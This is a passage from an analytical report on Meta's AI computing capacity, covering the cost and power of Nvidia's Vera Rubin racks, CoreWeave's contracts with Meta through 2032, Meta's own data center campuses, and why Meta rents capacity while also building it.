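The new racks use more power as well. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts per rack. A Blackwell rack draws around 120 kilowatts before cooling. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia raised the Rubin GPU's power limit by 500 watts, to 2,300. If every GPU ran at that limit, the GPUs alone would use 166 of the 180 kilowatts, leaving about 14 for everything else. Nvidia's estimate relies on software that manages power across the data center and, according to Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, lets operators install up to 40% more GPUs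 on the same supply.

Liquid cools the whole Vera Rubin rack and can enter at 45°C. This is warmer than the outside air in most places, so a data center can cool the liquid with outdoor air instead of refrigeration. The trays that hold the processors have no internal cables or hoses, which Nvidia says cuts the assembly time for each tray from hours to a minute. This could help CoreWeave fill a building sooner once the building has power.

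### How much cheaper Vera Rubin makes inference

Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin generates tokens at one-tenth the cost of the GB200, an earlier Blackwell rack. This figure is best understood as a projection for a favorable case, because Nvidia bases it on one language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with long prompts and fast responses, and says it is subject to change.

By July 2026, CoreWeave had run DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin rack and generated ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on the earlier Blackwell rack. It expected further improvements. The result supports Nvidia's claim about energy, but CoreWeave has an interest in a good result because it sells access to the racks. It also spent months working with Nvidia to get them running, and Nvidia owns nearly 13% of the company, according to Fortune (2026).

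An outside test found a smaller gain. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports results for the same language model on engineering samples, which are early versions of the hardware. Vera Rubin delivered 5.4 times GB200's performance per megawatt and 5 times its performance per dollar. The gain per dollar would still reduce the cost of a token by about 80%, compared with the 90% Nvidia advertises.

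Part of the disagreement may come from comparing Vera Rubin with Blackwell at different times, because software changes have improved Blackwell's performance. Ibarra and colleagues used the GB200's performance in July 2026, and note that Vera Rubin's lead would have been larger against the same rack in 2025, when the GB200's software was less mature. SiliconANGLE reports that CoreWeave increased the GB200's output per megawatt more than fourfold in three months by applying optimizations made for Vera Rubin.

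The required speed also makes a big difference. If each agent in the earlier example, with its 100 GB model and 16 GB cache per agent, must receive at least 60 tokens per second, a GPU with 8 TB per second of memory bandwidth can read 133 GB in the time available for one token. That is enough for the model and two agents' caches. A Rubin GPU can read 320 GB in the same time, enough for the model and the caches of all 11 agents that fit in its memory. It would serve more than five times as many agents, although its memory is only 2.4 times as fast. Rubin's advantage would be smaller with a lower speed requirement or shorter conversations.

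This helps explain how Nvidia could report even larger gains in August. Using a newer DeepSeek model and a workload that imitates agents, it measured up to 30 times the output per megawatt of a GB300 and claimed a cost per token up to 35 times lower. SemiAnalysis, which designed the workload, was still reviewing those results. The figures are maximums, so they are a poor guide to the average saving for a company with as many kinds of inference as Meta.

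CoreWeave may keep some of the savings from cheaper tokens instead of passing them on to Meta. Fortune reports that in August Intrator said CoreWeave's prices for Blackwell and Vera Rubin were "setting new highs". But Meta is paying to reserve machines, not by the token, so if better software later doubles their output, Meta gets twice as many tokens for the same payment.

### How much Vera Rubin hardware has arrived

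On June 1, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it was the first AI cloud provider with a fully tested and working Vera Rubin rack. CoreWeave says the rack used Dell servers. Mujtaba reports in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* that Oracle also received one of the first systems. By late July, Nvidia said that Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius.

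Large-scale deliveries followed in the fall, and Nvidia confirmed on November 17 that the rack had shipped. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports $20 billion in sales of the platform for the quarter that ended on October 25. That was about 17% of Nvidia's revenue, so Vera Rubin was already well past the testing stage.

The sales figure covers all of Nvidia's customers and doesn't show how many racks CoreWeave has received or set aside for Meta. If Meta's order is for 50,000 to 100,000 GPUs and half of them are Vera Rubin, CoreWeave will need roughly 350 to 700 racks for this contract alone.

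## Where will Meta's computing capacity come from, and when?

Meta is developing about 9 GW of AI data centers on five campuses, but only about 0.5 GW was running in October 2026. Most of the rest will start to open at the end of 2027 or in 2028. Much of the computing that Meta rents from cloud companies is due sooner, in 2026 and 2027, so CoreWeave matters more to Meta's near-term supply than to its long-term plans.

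The table lists the main sources of new capacity as of early December 2026. It leaves out the older data centers where Meta also runs AI.

| Source | First announced or reported | Size | Opening date | Announced or reported cost | Who owns the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, Ohio | July 2025 | 1 GW, of which about 0.47 GW was running in October 2026 | Partly open; full size projected for the third quarter of 2028 | About $10 billion | Meta owns the chips |
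| Lebanon, Indiana | February 2026 | 1 GW | End of 2027 or early 2028 | More than $10 billion | Probably Meta |
| El Paso, Texas | October 2025 | 1 GW | From 2028 | About $14 billion without chips | A venture with BlackRock owns the buildings; Meta will probably own the chips |
| Canada | By July 2026 | 1 GW | Unknown | About $10 billion | Probably Meta |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | 5 GW | From 2027 or 2028 (reports differ) | More than $50 billion, or $250 billion with chips | A venture with Blue Owl owns the buildings; Meta will probably own the chips |
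| Crusoe, Texas and Missouri | June 2026 | About 1.6 GW | Unknown | Undisclosed | Unclear |
| CoreWeave, two large orders | September 2025 and April 2026 | Undisclosed, perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 GW | The $21 billion order probably starts in 2027 | About $35 billion | CoreWeave |
| Google Cloud | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Billions of dollars | Google |
| Google Cloud, not yet signed | December 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Google |
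| Crux AI, not yet signed | December 2026 | About 0.375 GW | 2027 | Tens of billions of dollars | Probably Crux AI |

### What the sizes, dates and costs cover

The opening dates are for the first part of each campus. Meta (2026) said that El Paso would start bringing capacity online in 2028, but a 1 GW campus can take much longer to fill.

The sizes aren't perfectly comparable either. The 5 GW at Hyperion is IT capacity, the power for the computers alone. It's often unclear whether the figures in other announcements also include power for cooling.

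Most of the announced cost figures seem to leave out the chips. Meta's $14 billion budget for El Paso covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to build $14B El Paso data center campus with BlackRock* (2026) notes that Meta didn't mention the chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Hyperion will cost $250 billion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips and some related items. The announced figure for Hyperion is $50 billion, a fifth of that total.

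Prometheus provides a second estimate of the cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the 471 megawatts running at the site cost about $17.8 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt including chips. It is part of a directory that the research group compiles from satellite images, regulatory filings and other evidence. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, El Paso would cost three or four times its announced budget once Meta had filled it with servers.

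CoreWeave's $21 billion price includes the chips and the cost of running them, while El Paso's budget of $10 billion or $14 billion includes neither. It is therefore misleading to conclude from these figures that Meta is spending more on renting than on building.

### El Paso and Lebanon

Meta was already planning its El Paso data center when it raised the budget, two weeks before CoreWeave announced its contract. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026) described the new budget as a jump from earlier projections.

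But Meta had already broken ground in El Paso in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Building New Gigawatt-Sized Data Center in Texas* (2025) reported at the time that the site would eventually reach 1 GW and was due online in 2028, and neither figure changed in March 2026. The original $1.5 billion was only for a first phase, which Meta clarified by editing its announcement a few hours after publishing it.

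Meta committed more firmly to the later phases in March. In October it had said the site "can scale" to 1 GW, but in March it said the site "will now officially grow" to that size. It also raised its estimate of the peak construction workforce from 1,800 to more than 4,000. By late July, more than 2,300 workers were on site.

Meta was already planning to rent capacity before the spring of 2026. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Meta (2025) told investors that it would meet its growing needs by building data centers and contracting with outside cloud companies. By then it had already signed its first large order with CoreWeave.

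In July 2026 Meta moved its El Paso campus into a new venture. Funds managed by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, will own 80% of it. Meta will lease the whole campus and be its only occupant at first. The budget rose again, to about $14 billion. SiliconANGLE suggests that Meta may have chosen a more advanced design than at its other 1 GW sites, or may want El Paso for a cloud business. A simpler possibility is that the earlier figure of "more than $10 billion" was always a minimum.

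Lebanon started later than El Paso but could open first. Meta broke ground there on February 11, 2026, and expects the campus to be operating about two years later, at the end of 2027 or in early 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). Meta says the site could support its social media business as well as AI, so some of its gigawatt may go to ordinary servers.

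Much less is known about the Canadian site. SiliconANGLE lists it among Meta's 1 GW projects, but Deutscher later put the number of Meta's largest clusters at four, not five. Without the Canadian site, Meta's own projects would total about 8 GW.

### Prometheus

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is the only one of the five campuses already running AI on a large scale. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that it was "coming online in '26", according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). Meta met that date for part of the site.

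Meta used whatever buildings it could get. Epoch AI describes a mixture of ordinary data centers, weatherproof tents and colocation facilities, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling for other companies' computers. The first tents took about 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. Meta is putting up a similar building at a smaller site in Los Lunas, New Mexico, which Epoch AI estimates at 87 megawatts. After ten months the building's shell was complete, but it didn't appear to be operating.

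Even with tents, Meta has had to wait for power. Williams, a natural gas company, is building two 200-megawatt gas plants for the campus under a ten-year agreement. Cleanview reports that both were due to be finished in the third quarter of 2026.

An infrared drone video from August 31 showed bright roof vents on four tents in a group of six, which meant that the computers inside were giving off heat. The nearby gas plant was running turbines with about 139 megawatts of capacity, 69% of its total. Epoch AI notes that this fits well with four of the six tents being in use. Another twelve tents farther north looked finished but were not yet connected to a power plant.

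Epoch AI put Prometheus's running capacity at 471 megawatts by October, with as much computing power as 536,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPU that many AI developers used in 2023. The newsletter measuredai, in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, reports more than 500 megawatts installed and says Meta was aiming for 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Epoch AI doesn't expect the site to reach 1 gigawatt until the third quarter of 2028. If so, Prometheus will reach full size at least a year and a half late.

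Epoch AI assumes in its projection that the chips Meta adds will do as much work per watt as those already there, which it thinks are Nvidia B300s from the Blackwell generation. If Meta installs Vera Rubin or newer chips instead, the site's computing power will grow faster than its power supply.

Meta has also made nuclear power deals for Prometheus with TerraPower, Oklo and Vistra. WOSU's *Meta secures supply of nuclear power to energize AI data centers* (2026) reports that the deals would provide enough electricity for about 5 million homes. But new reactors take many years to build, so any that these deals depend on will add little to Meta's power supply in 2027.

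### Hyperion

Meta announced Hyperion in December 2024 as a $10 billion project with more than 2 GW of capacity. Quartz (2026) gives a later price of $27 billion for 2 GW. On July 13, 2026, Meta expanded the plan to 5 GW and more than $50 billion. Tom's Hardware notes that Zuckerberg had named 5 GW as the eventual target a year earlier.

At 5 GW, Hyperion is more than half of the capacity Meta is developing, so its opening date matters a lot, but reports disagree on it. In July 2025 Gizmodo gave 2027, while measuredai gives 2028. Some of the power will have to come from plants that don't exist yet. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* says that Meta's latest agreement with the utility Entergy will fund three large batteries and seven new gas-fired plants, presumably seven of the ten that Deutscher counts. Hyperion will therefore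 probably reach its full size in stages over several years.

Louisiana Economic Development also describes Hyperion as Meta's largest training cluster. Some of the 5 GW will probably be used to train new models, and won't be available for the kind of inference that Meta rents CoreWeave's capacity to run.

### Crusoe, Google Cloud and other suppliers

Meta's largest known deal with an outside supplier is with Crusoe, a company that builds and runs large data centers for AI. Stan (2026), in *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*, reports that Meta will get about 1.6 GW from sites in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. Among Meta's own campuses, only Hyperion will provide more. The report relies on a Bloomberg article with unnamed sources and gives no price or opening date.

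Google, one of Meta's main competitors in advertising and AI, is also a supplier. According to reports in April 2026, Meta had signed a multiyear agreement worth billions of dollars to use tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for AI, through Google Cloud.

财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026) cites news reports from December 2, 2026, that Meta was close to signing two further deals to rent computing capacity, each worth tens of billions of dollars. One is a five-year lease of TPUs from Google Cloud. The other is for about 375 megawatts from Crux AI, a company that the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2026.

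Crux AI plans to rent out 500 megawatts of TPUs in 2027, and Meta would take three-quarters of that supply. Blackstone has invested $5 billion, and Crux AI has asked its banks to increase a $22 billion loan to $29 billion because demand was higher than it expected. The terms of both deals could still change, so neither should count as firm capacity yet.

The estimate that CoreWeave's $21 billion order is for 125 to 250 megawatts is consistent with the reported price of the Crux AI deal, "tens of billions". At the price per megawatt that the estimate implies, the Crux AI deal's 375 megawatts would cost between $31 billion and $63 billion over six years. This is only a rough check, because TPUs may cost more or less to rent than Nvidia's GPUs and the length of the Crux AI deal is unknown.

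Meta rents from other neoclouds too, including Nebius, but its accounts don't show how much it is buying from Nebius or when the capacity will arrive. Meta also has a $14.72 billion obligation to an unnamed cloud company, which could be Nebius.

### Leasing a building and renting a computing service

When a company announces a deal for a certain number of gigawatts, it may be leasing a building or renting a finished computing service.

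If Meta leases a building, the landlord provides the space, power and cooling. Meta still has to choose and order the servers, wait for delivery, then install and maintain them. It can use any chips it likes, and it keeps them when the lease ends. It also has to pay for them, and at Prometheus and Hyperion they seem to cost much more than the building. El Paso will work this way, under a lease with an initial term of four years and four options to extend, for up to 20 years in total. The colocation part of Prometheus is similar.

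If Meta rents a computing service, the supplier does all of this and gives Meta access to working machines. CoreWeave and Google Cloud provide this kind of capacity. Meta doesn't need to pay for the chips up front or get its own place in the queue for them, but it can choose only from the hardware the supplier offers, and it owns none of that hardware when the rental ends.

Crusoe builds data centers for outside customers and also runs its own cloud, and it is unclear which kind of deal Meta has with it. According to ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026), Crusoe's 4.9 GW of contracted capacity includes both kinds of project.

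The size of the deal suggests a lease. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Prometheus, 1.6 GW of data centers would cost about $60 billion with chips. Without chips, at $10 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $16 billion to $22 billion, which a young company could finance much more easily. But this is only a guess, and Crusoe could have found partners to pay for the chips.

How much computing Meta is renting depends heavily on whether the Crusoe deal is a lease. If it is, Meta will have to buy the servers for those 1.6 GW itself. The finished computing services of known or estimated size would then total well under 1 GW, even if Meta signs with Crux AI.

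### Which chips Meta uses

In April 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was installing new Nvidia AI systems, "significant amounts" of AI chips from AMD (Nvidia's main rival in GPUs), and more than 1 GW of custom AI chips that it is developing with the chip company Broadcom. One gigawatt of the custom chips would be enough to fill Meta's El Paso data center. Meta gave no figure for the AMD chips and no date by which all the custom chips would be running.

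A GPU has to suit many customers with different programs. A company that designs its own chip can leave out what it doesn't need, and may get more work from each watt and each dollar. Meta runs the same few ranking and advertising models an enormous number of times, so it has more to gain from custom chips than most companies. But a specialized chip may not suit the next generation of models. Engineers also have to adapt and test a model for each kind of chip it runs on, which takes time and makes it harder to move work from one data center to another.

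Using several kinds of chips also gives Meta more bargaining power. In July, Li said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the custom chips would give Meta flexibility and "supply chain leverage". If Nvidia raises its prices or can't deliver enough, Meta can move some of its work to other hardware.

Buying several kinds of chips helps less when the shortage is in a part they all need. In April, Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure by $10 billion, mostly because components, particularly memory, had become more expensive. Custom chips, AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs all need fast memory, so Meta can't avoid the higher prices by buying fewer chips from Nvidia.

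The TPUs that Meta rents from Google are a fourth kind of chip. Meta seems to be choosing its cloud suppliers partly for their hardware, renting Nvidia systems from CoreWeave and TPUs from Google. The Crux AI deal alone would give Meta TPU capacity equal, in watts, to more than a third of the custom chip capacity it announced in April.

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom may help pay for Meta's building program, for which Meta buys their products. Deutscher reports that when Meta announced a large share sale in October 2026, the three companies expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the shares.

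### Meta Compute

Meta Compute is Meta's initiative to plan, build and finance its AI infrastructure. Zuckerberg said in April that one of its main goals was to build computing capacity more efficiently than anyone else in the industry. Meta described the El Paso venture as part of this effort, which combines its own experience building data centers with money from outside investors. According to Catenaa, Meta has committed to building tens of gigawatts this decade. The 9 GW on its five campuses would be only part of that total.

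On the July call, Li said Meta's plans for the near term differ from its plans for later years. For 2026 and 2027, Meta wants as much capacity as it can get because it is confident it can use it. "Near term capacity is more valuable than long term capacity," she said.

Meta finds it harder to predict how much capacity it will need for 2028 and beyond, so it is building the data centers and networks now and will decide later how many servers to put in them. Because servers go out of date much sooner than buildings, it makes sense to buy them as late as possible. Li had told investors in April that Meta could bring the capacity online more slowly if it needed less than expected.

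This helps explain the gap between Hyperion's two prices. The $50 billion is roughly what Meta has announced, while the $250 billion assumes that Meta eventually fills all 5 GW with chips. The gigawatts Meta announces for its campuses are best understood as the most they could hold. Meta's orders from CoreWeave are smaller, but they are for machines it has already agreed to pay for.

### How much of the total comes from CoreWeave

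CoreWeave's share can only be estimated roughly. If the $21 billion order needs 125 to 250 megawatts, the $14.2 billion order from September 2025 would need another 65 to 130 megawatts, assuming the same prices per GPU and 2 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU. Together, the two orders would need about 200 to 400 megawatts.

The sources in the table with a known or estimated size add up to a little over 11 GW. CoreWeave would supply about 2 to 3% of that. Its true share of the planned capacity is probably lower, because the total leaves out Google Cloud, Nebius and Meta's older data centers.

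CoreWeave's share will be much larger at the end of 2027 if it delivers on time. Prometheus should have between 0.5 and 1 GW running by then, and Crux AI could add 0.375 GW. Lebanon may have only just opened, and El Paso will not have opened yet. If CoreWeave has delivered both orders in full by then, it will supply roughly 12 to 30% of the combined capacity from Prometheus, Crux AI and CoreWeave. Capacity from Google Cloud, Nebius or Crusoe would reduce that percentage, but CoreWeave would still be one of the larger sources of new capacity that Meta could use that year.

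## Why does Meta rent capacity while building its own?

Meta says it rents because cloud companies can supply computing capacity in 2026 and 2027, before most of its own new data centers open. It has also repeatedly needed more capacity than it forecast. These reasons explain fairly well why Meta rents, but not why the CoreWeave contract runs to December 2032, about four years after Meta's El Paso data center opens. The contract is probably that long partly because CoreWeave needs to recover its investment, though neither company has said so.

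In 2026, Meta also considered selling computing capacity, even though it says it doesn't have enough. High market prices could explain this, but the shortage may also be less severe than Meta's executives suggest.

### What Meta has said

In its third-quarter results in October 2025, Meta told investors that its computing needs had "continued to expand meaningfully", even compared with its expectations three months earlier. It planned to meet them by building data centers and contracting with cloud companies. Zuckerberg defended the spending to analysts the same day, saying "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). According to the investing platform Longport's account of the call, the worst case for Meta was having built capacity a few years too soon.

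These remarks explain why Meta wanted more capacity, but not why it would rent some of it from other companies. On Meta's first-quarter call in April 2026, Li said the cloud deals that would start during 2026 and 2027 were "allowing us to scale more quickly".

Li gave more detail to analysts in July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026). Benjamin Black of Deutsche Bank asked when Meta's own data centers would reduce its need for outside clouds. Li gave no date, but said that much of the capacity Meta was building or leasing would arrive in later years and that the cloud deals would bring in capacity sooner. Later in the call, she described those deals as "the fastest way" to add capacity for 2026 and 2027, because the suppliers have "pre-staged capacity available". She also said that Meta's own data centers give it more efficiency and control over the long term.

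Li was talking about cloud deals in general and didn't mention CoreWeave. Her reasons probably apply to the $21 billion contract, since it is one of the largest of those deals, but Meta has never explained that contract in particular.

Four explanations for the contract are plausible, and Meta has stated some of them more clearly than others.

| Explanation | Who has given it |
|---|---|
| Speed | Meta, in April and July 2026 |
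| Demand above forecast | Meta, since October 2025 |
| Early access to scarce power and new hardware | Mostly an inference by outsiders, though Li has mentioned "pre-staged capacity" and CoreWeave advertises early access to Vera Rubin |
| Flexibility | Meta, as an aim of its whole infrastructure plan; outsiders can only infer that it applies to the CoreWeave contract |

### Speed

Most of Meta's capital expenditure will turn into capacity after 2027, according to the headline of Dolphin Research's *META (Follow-up call Trans)* (2026), a set of notes on a call Meta held in January. Meta therefore couldn't fix a shortage in 2027 just by raising its construction budget in 2026.

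Meta signed the CoreWeave order on March 31, 2026, and CoreWeave will probably start delivering in 2027. If Meta had broken ground on another campus that day and built it as quickly as it expects to build the one in Lebanon, Indiana, the campus would open in the spring of 2028. Renting therefore gets Meta capacity up to about a year sooner.

Meta can build faster by using tents. The first ones at Prometheus took about 16 months, and at that pace a tent started in March 2026 would be ready by the end of July 2027, which might be no later than some of CoreWeave's deliveries. But twelve of the tents at Prometheus still had no electricity in August 2026. CoreWeave's advantage is probably that it already has buildings with power, or expects to have them soon, so it doesn't need to build faster than Meta.

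This may also be what Li meant by "pre-staged". CoreWeave can't have had all of Meta's machines ready when Meta signed, because some will be Vera Rubin systems, and CoreWeave didn't have a fully tested rack of those until June. Other suppliers may have had working machines to offer right away.

### Why the contract runs to 2032

Meta's contract with CoreWeave runs through 2032, about five years longer than Meta would need if it were renting capacity only until its El Paso data center opened. At the contract's average rate, Meta would pay $3.5 billion for 2027 and $17.5 billion for the next five years. It will probably pay less for 2027, since CoreWeave will need time to bring all the capacity online.

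A campus doesn't reach full capacity on the day it opens, so the gap could last longer than a year. But even if Meta's own sites didn't catch up until the end of 2029, half of the $21 billion would still pay for later years, so the contract is more than a stopgap.

The length of the CoreWeave contract is harder to understand. Li said on Meta's main July call that the company is putting off "buying chips and other big-ticket items" for 2028 and beyond. Yet in 2026 it agreed to pay CoreWeave for particular machines until 2032, by which time several newer generations of chips will probably be available.

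One possible reason is that CoreWeave needs a long contract to recover what it spends. It has to buy the servers and get them running before it earns most of the rent. Epoch AI's estimate for Prometheus was about $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that cost, the 125 to 250 megawatts that Meta's order may need would cost between $4.8 billion and $9.5 billion. Compare this with what Meta would pay over different periods at the average rate:

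- One year would bring in $3.5 billion, which is less than even the low estimate.
- Two years would bring in $7 billion, enough for the low estimate but not the high one.
- Three years would bring in $10.5 billion, enough for both, but CoreWeave also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest. At the high estimate, it might need four years or more.

CoreWeave could have accepted a shorter contract and then looked for another customer, but nobody in 2026 could predict what its used machines would rent for by then. It would probably have wanted a much higher rent to take that risk.

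Cost recovery therefore explains why Meta couldn't easily rent for a single year, but it doesn't clearly explain why the contract lasts six. CoreWeave's large contracts averaged about four years when it went public. The calculation is also rough because it uses an assumed price per GPU to estimate how many GPUs Meta ordered. If the actual price is lower, CoreWeave has to supply more GPUs for the same $21 billion and will take longer to recover its costs.

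The rest of the contract length may reflect CoreWeave's bargaining power. By August 2026, its chief executive was describing its capacity as sold out, and a supplier with more demand than it can meet can choose the customers who will commit for longest.

Meta may also have wanted a long contract. Li said in July that she expected computing capacity across the industry to "remain tight for the foreseeable future". If she is right, it makes sense to lock in a 2026 price for as long as possible. Prices have moved in Meta's favor so far, since CoreWeave was charging record rates for Blackwell and Vera Rubin in August.

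On the follow-up call, MoffettNathanson analyst Michael Nathanson asked whether building would get easier after 2027 for other companies as well as Meta, and whether companies would then build too much. Li answered that Meta hoped to use everything it was building and was less certain of its needs from 2028 onward. She didn't say what she expected other companies to do. If supply catches up with demand, Meta could be paying 2026 prices for aging machines from 2029 to 2032.

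Those machines would probably still be useful. Zuckerberg told investors in July that Meta wants advanced models for very hard problems and simpler, more efficient ones for the vast majority of requests. Older GPUs could run the simpler models in the contract's last years. That reduces the cost of being wrong about demand, but it doesn't explain why Meta committed to those years in advance.

### Demand above forecast

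Meta has been saying for more than a year that it needs more computing power than it had planned. In April 2026 Li attributed this to advances in AI and to the new projects Meta's teams kept finding, including ways for employees to use AI. When Kenneth Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked on the July call whether Meta's push for capacity in 2026 and 2027 reflected demand or supply, Li replied that Meta was "supply constrained", even in its core business.

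The CoreWeave deal also supports this explanation. Part of the $21 billion comes from an option in an earlier order. A buyer asks for an option when it isn't sure it will need more, and exercises it when the need looks real. If the option was in the September 2025 order, as seems likely, Meta took only about six months to decide that the original $14.2 billion of capacity wasn't enough.

Usage has grown as well. Zuckerberg said in July that 60% more people were using the Meta AI assistant each day than before Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark. More than a million businesses were using Meta's business agents each week. Both figures come from Meta, and neither measures how much computing the extra use requires.

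Meta's budget for 2026 rose partly because the same capacity became more expensive, so the increase is weaker evidence of growing capacity than it looks. At the start of the year, Meta expected capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion. By October it expected $135 billion to $145 billion, Gerut reports. The increase in April was mostly due to more expensive components, and Li said the change in July only narrowed the range as the year went on.

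Underestimating demand leads Meta to rent when it finds out too late to build. Meta is also building more in response to demand, but a large campus takes two years or more, so it would have had to start by about 2025 to have the capacity ready in 2027. It broke ground in El Paso in October 2025, the same month it told investors that its needs had grown again, and that site will open in 2028. By that October, it was largely too late to build a conventional campus for 2027, so Meta had to get most of any extra capacity for that year from companies that already had sites.

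The word "constrained" may also be misleading. Li explained that Meta still had "numerous ROI positive places" to put more computing power, meaning uses that would earn more than they cost. A company can be short of capacity in this sense while serving all its users promptly. Meta's executives also had a reason to emphasize demand, because they were defending record spending to worried investors.

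Past experience gives their claim some support. Li said that extra capacity had proved extremely valuable before, when Meta used it to expand its video service, Reels. But people were already watching Reels, and it isn't yet clear whether Meta's agents can attract billions of users.

Better software could also reduce the need for capacity. In October 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta planned to make its personal agent, which the article calls Muse, ten times as efficient in its use of computing power within a year, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). If Meta succeeds, the agent will be cheaper to run and might attract enough extra use to fill the freed capacity. Meta's plans seem to depend on that. If use grows by less, Meta will have less need for the machines it has agreed to rent until 2032.

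### Early access to scarce power and new hardware

Power is scarce partly because the industry didn't expect to need so much of it. Li said in July that companies had historically "underbuilt" for AI, which made existing capacity "extremely valuable". This overlaps with the argument about speed, since waiting for power is a large part of why building is slow.

But scarcity also gives Meta a reason to hold on to capacity. If Meta rented for only a year, CoreWeave could then rent the capacity to another customer, possibly one of Meta's rivals. Meta's contract prevents this until the end of 2032. That would help explain the contract's length, though Meta has never mentioned it as a motive.

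The amount of power is small for Meta, however, at less than 3% of what its own five campuses should eventually have. CoreWeave has also had trouble getting enough finished buildings with electricity. If Meta mainly wanted long-term power, it would do better to develop or lease sites where it could replace the chips as they aged, because it has no right to CoreWeave's site after the contract ends.

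Early access to new hardware is an even weaker reason for Meta to rent from CoreWeave. CoreWeave had a fully tested Vera Rubin rack before other AI cloud companies, but several of them had racks running by late July 2026. A lead that short doesn't matter much in a contract that probably starts in 2027. Meta also buys new Nvidia systems directly, so it doesn't need a cloud company to get them.

CoreWeave could still save Meta some work, because its experience with the first racks might help it bring later ones into service with fewer problems. That would be a reason to choose CoreWeave over a less experienced supplier, but it would hardly justify renting until 2032.

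### Flexibility

Meta has committed to pay CoreWeave until December 2032, so it can't stop paying if it no longer needs the capacity. Companies often rent to have that option.

Meta has more freedom with the data centers it builds, since it can bring them online more slowly if it needs less capacity than it expected. When Li talked about flexibility on the April call, she mainly meant Meta's own data centers and its deals for components. She gave speed as the reason for the cloud deals.

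Meta's data center ventures also offer more flexibility than the CoreWeave contract. Li said on the follow-up call that the ventures let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years. If Meta leaves, it may have to cover some of the investors' losses under a guarantee, but Li said the guarantee's value falls over time.

The table shows what Meta could do if it found in 2029 that it had more computing power than it needed.

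| Source of capacity | Meta's options in 2029 | What it would still have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave contract | Use the machines for less valuable work, or negotiate with CoreWeave | The agreed fees until December 2032 |
| Meta's own campuses | Delay buying servers and leave some halls empty | The cost of the buildings, and of any servers it had already bought |
| Data center ventures | Delay buying servers, or leave when a lease term ends | Rent until then, and possibly part of the investors' losses |

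The comparison is a little unfair to CoreWeave, because an empty hall provides no computing power. To have its own capacity in 2027, Meta would need to buy servers by then, and it couldn't undo that purchase in 2029 either. But it could sell the used servers or rent them out, whereas the master agreement requires CoreWeave's approval for Meta to rent out the machines it leases. Renting does give Meta more freedom after 2032, when it can leave without having to deal with an old building or obsolete chips.

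A fixed contract may also be easier for Meta to accept when it can adjust the rest of its plan. Meta can be fairly confident that it will need at least a few hundred megawatts of AI capacity in 2032, even if it doesn't know whether it will need 5 GW or 15 GW. It could commit to renting a small amount for six years and vary how quickly it fills its own data centers. This makes the CoreWeave contract less risky than it would be alone, but the flexibility would come from Meta's data centers rather than from CoreWeave.

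### Meta's plans to sell computing capacity

On July 1, 2026, less than three months after CoreWeave announced the $21 billion contract, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess computing capacity. The plans could still change, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Stanciuc's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026) notes that the business would compete with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

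CoreWeave's shares fell by 10.8% that day and those of Nebius by 12.4%, because investors feared that Meta would spend less with these suppliers and also compete with them. Meta's own shares rose by more than 10%. The existing CoreWeave contract was at little risk, since Meta can't cancel it just because its needs have changed, but investors had more reason to worry about new orders.

Zuckerberg soon confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea. On Meta's July 29 earnings call, he explained that many customers were offering to rent its computing capacity at "a significant premium" to its cost. On the follow-up call, Li said the same offers were at "multiples" of what Meta had paid, which suggests a much larger profit.

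Neither of them explained exactly what they were comparing. If a customer offered to pay more over two years than Meta had paid for the machines, Meta would recover the purchase price and still own them afterward. If the offers were only higher than Meta's yearly cost of owning and running the machines, the profit would be much smaller. Meta published no prices, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

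The best-known potential customer was Anthropic, which develops Claude. In mid-July, the New York Times reported that Anthropic was discussing leasing computing capacity from Meta for two years and paying in monthly installments. The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) puts the value at more than $10 billion and describes the talks as preliminary. Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic*, which relies on the same Times report, puts it at up to $10 billion.

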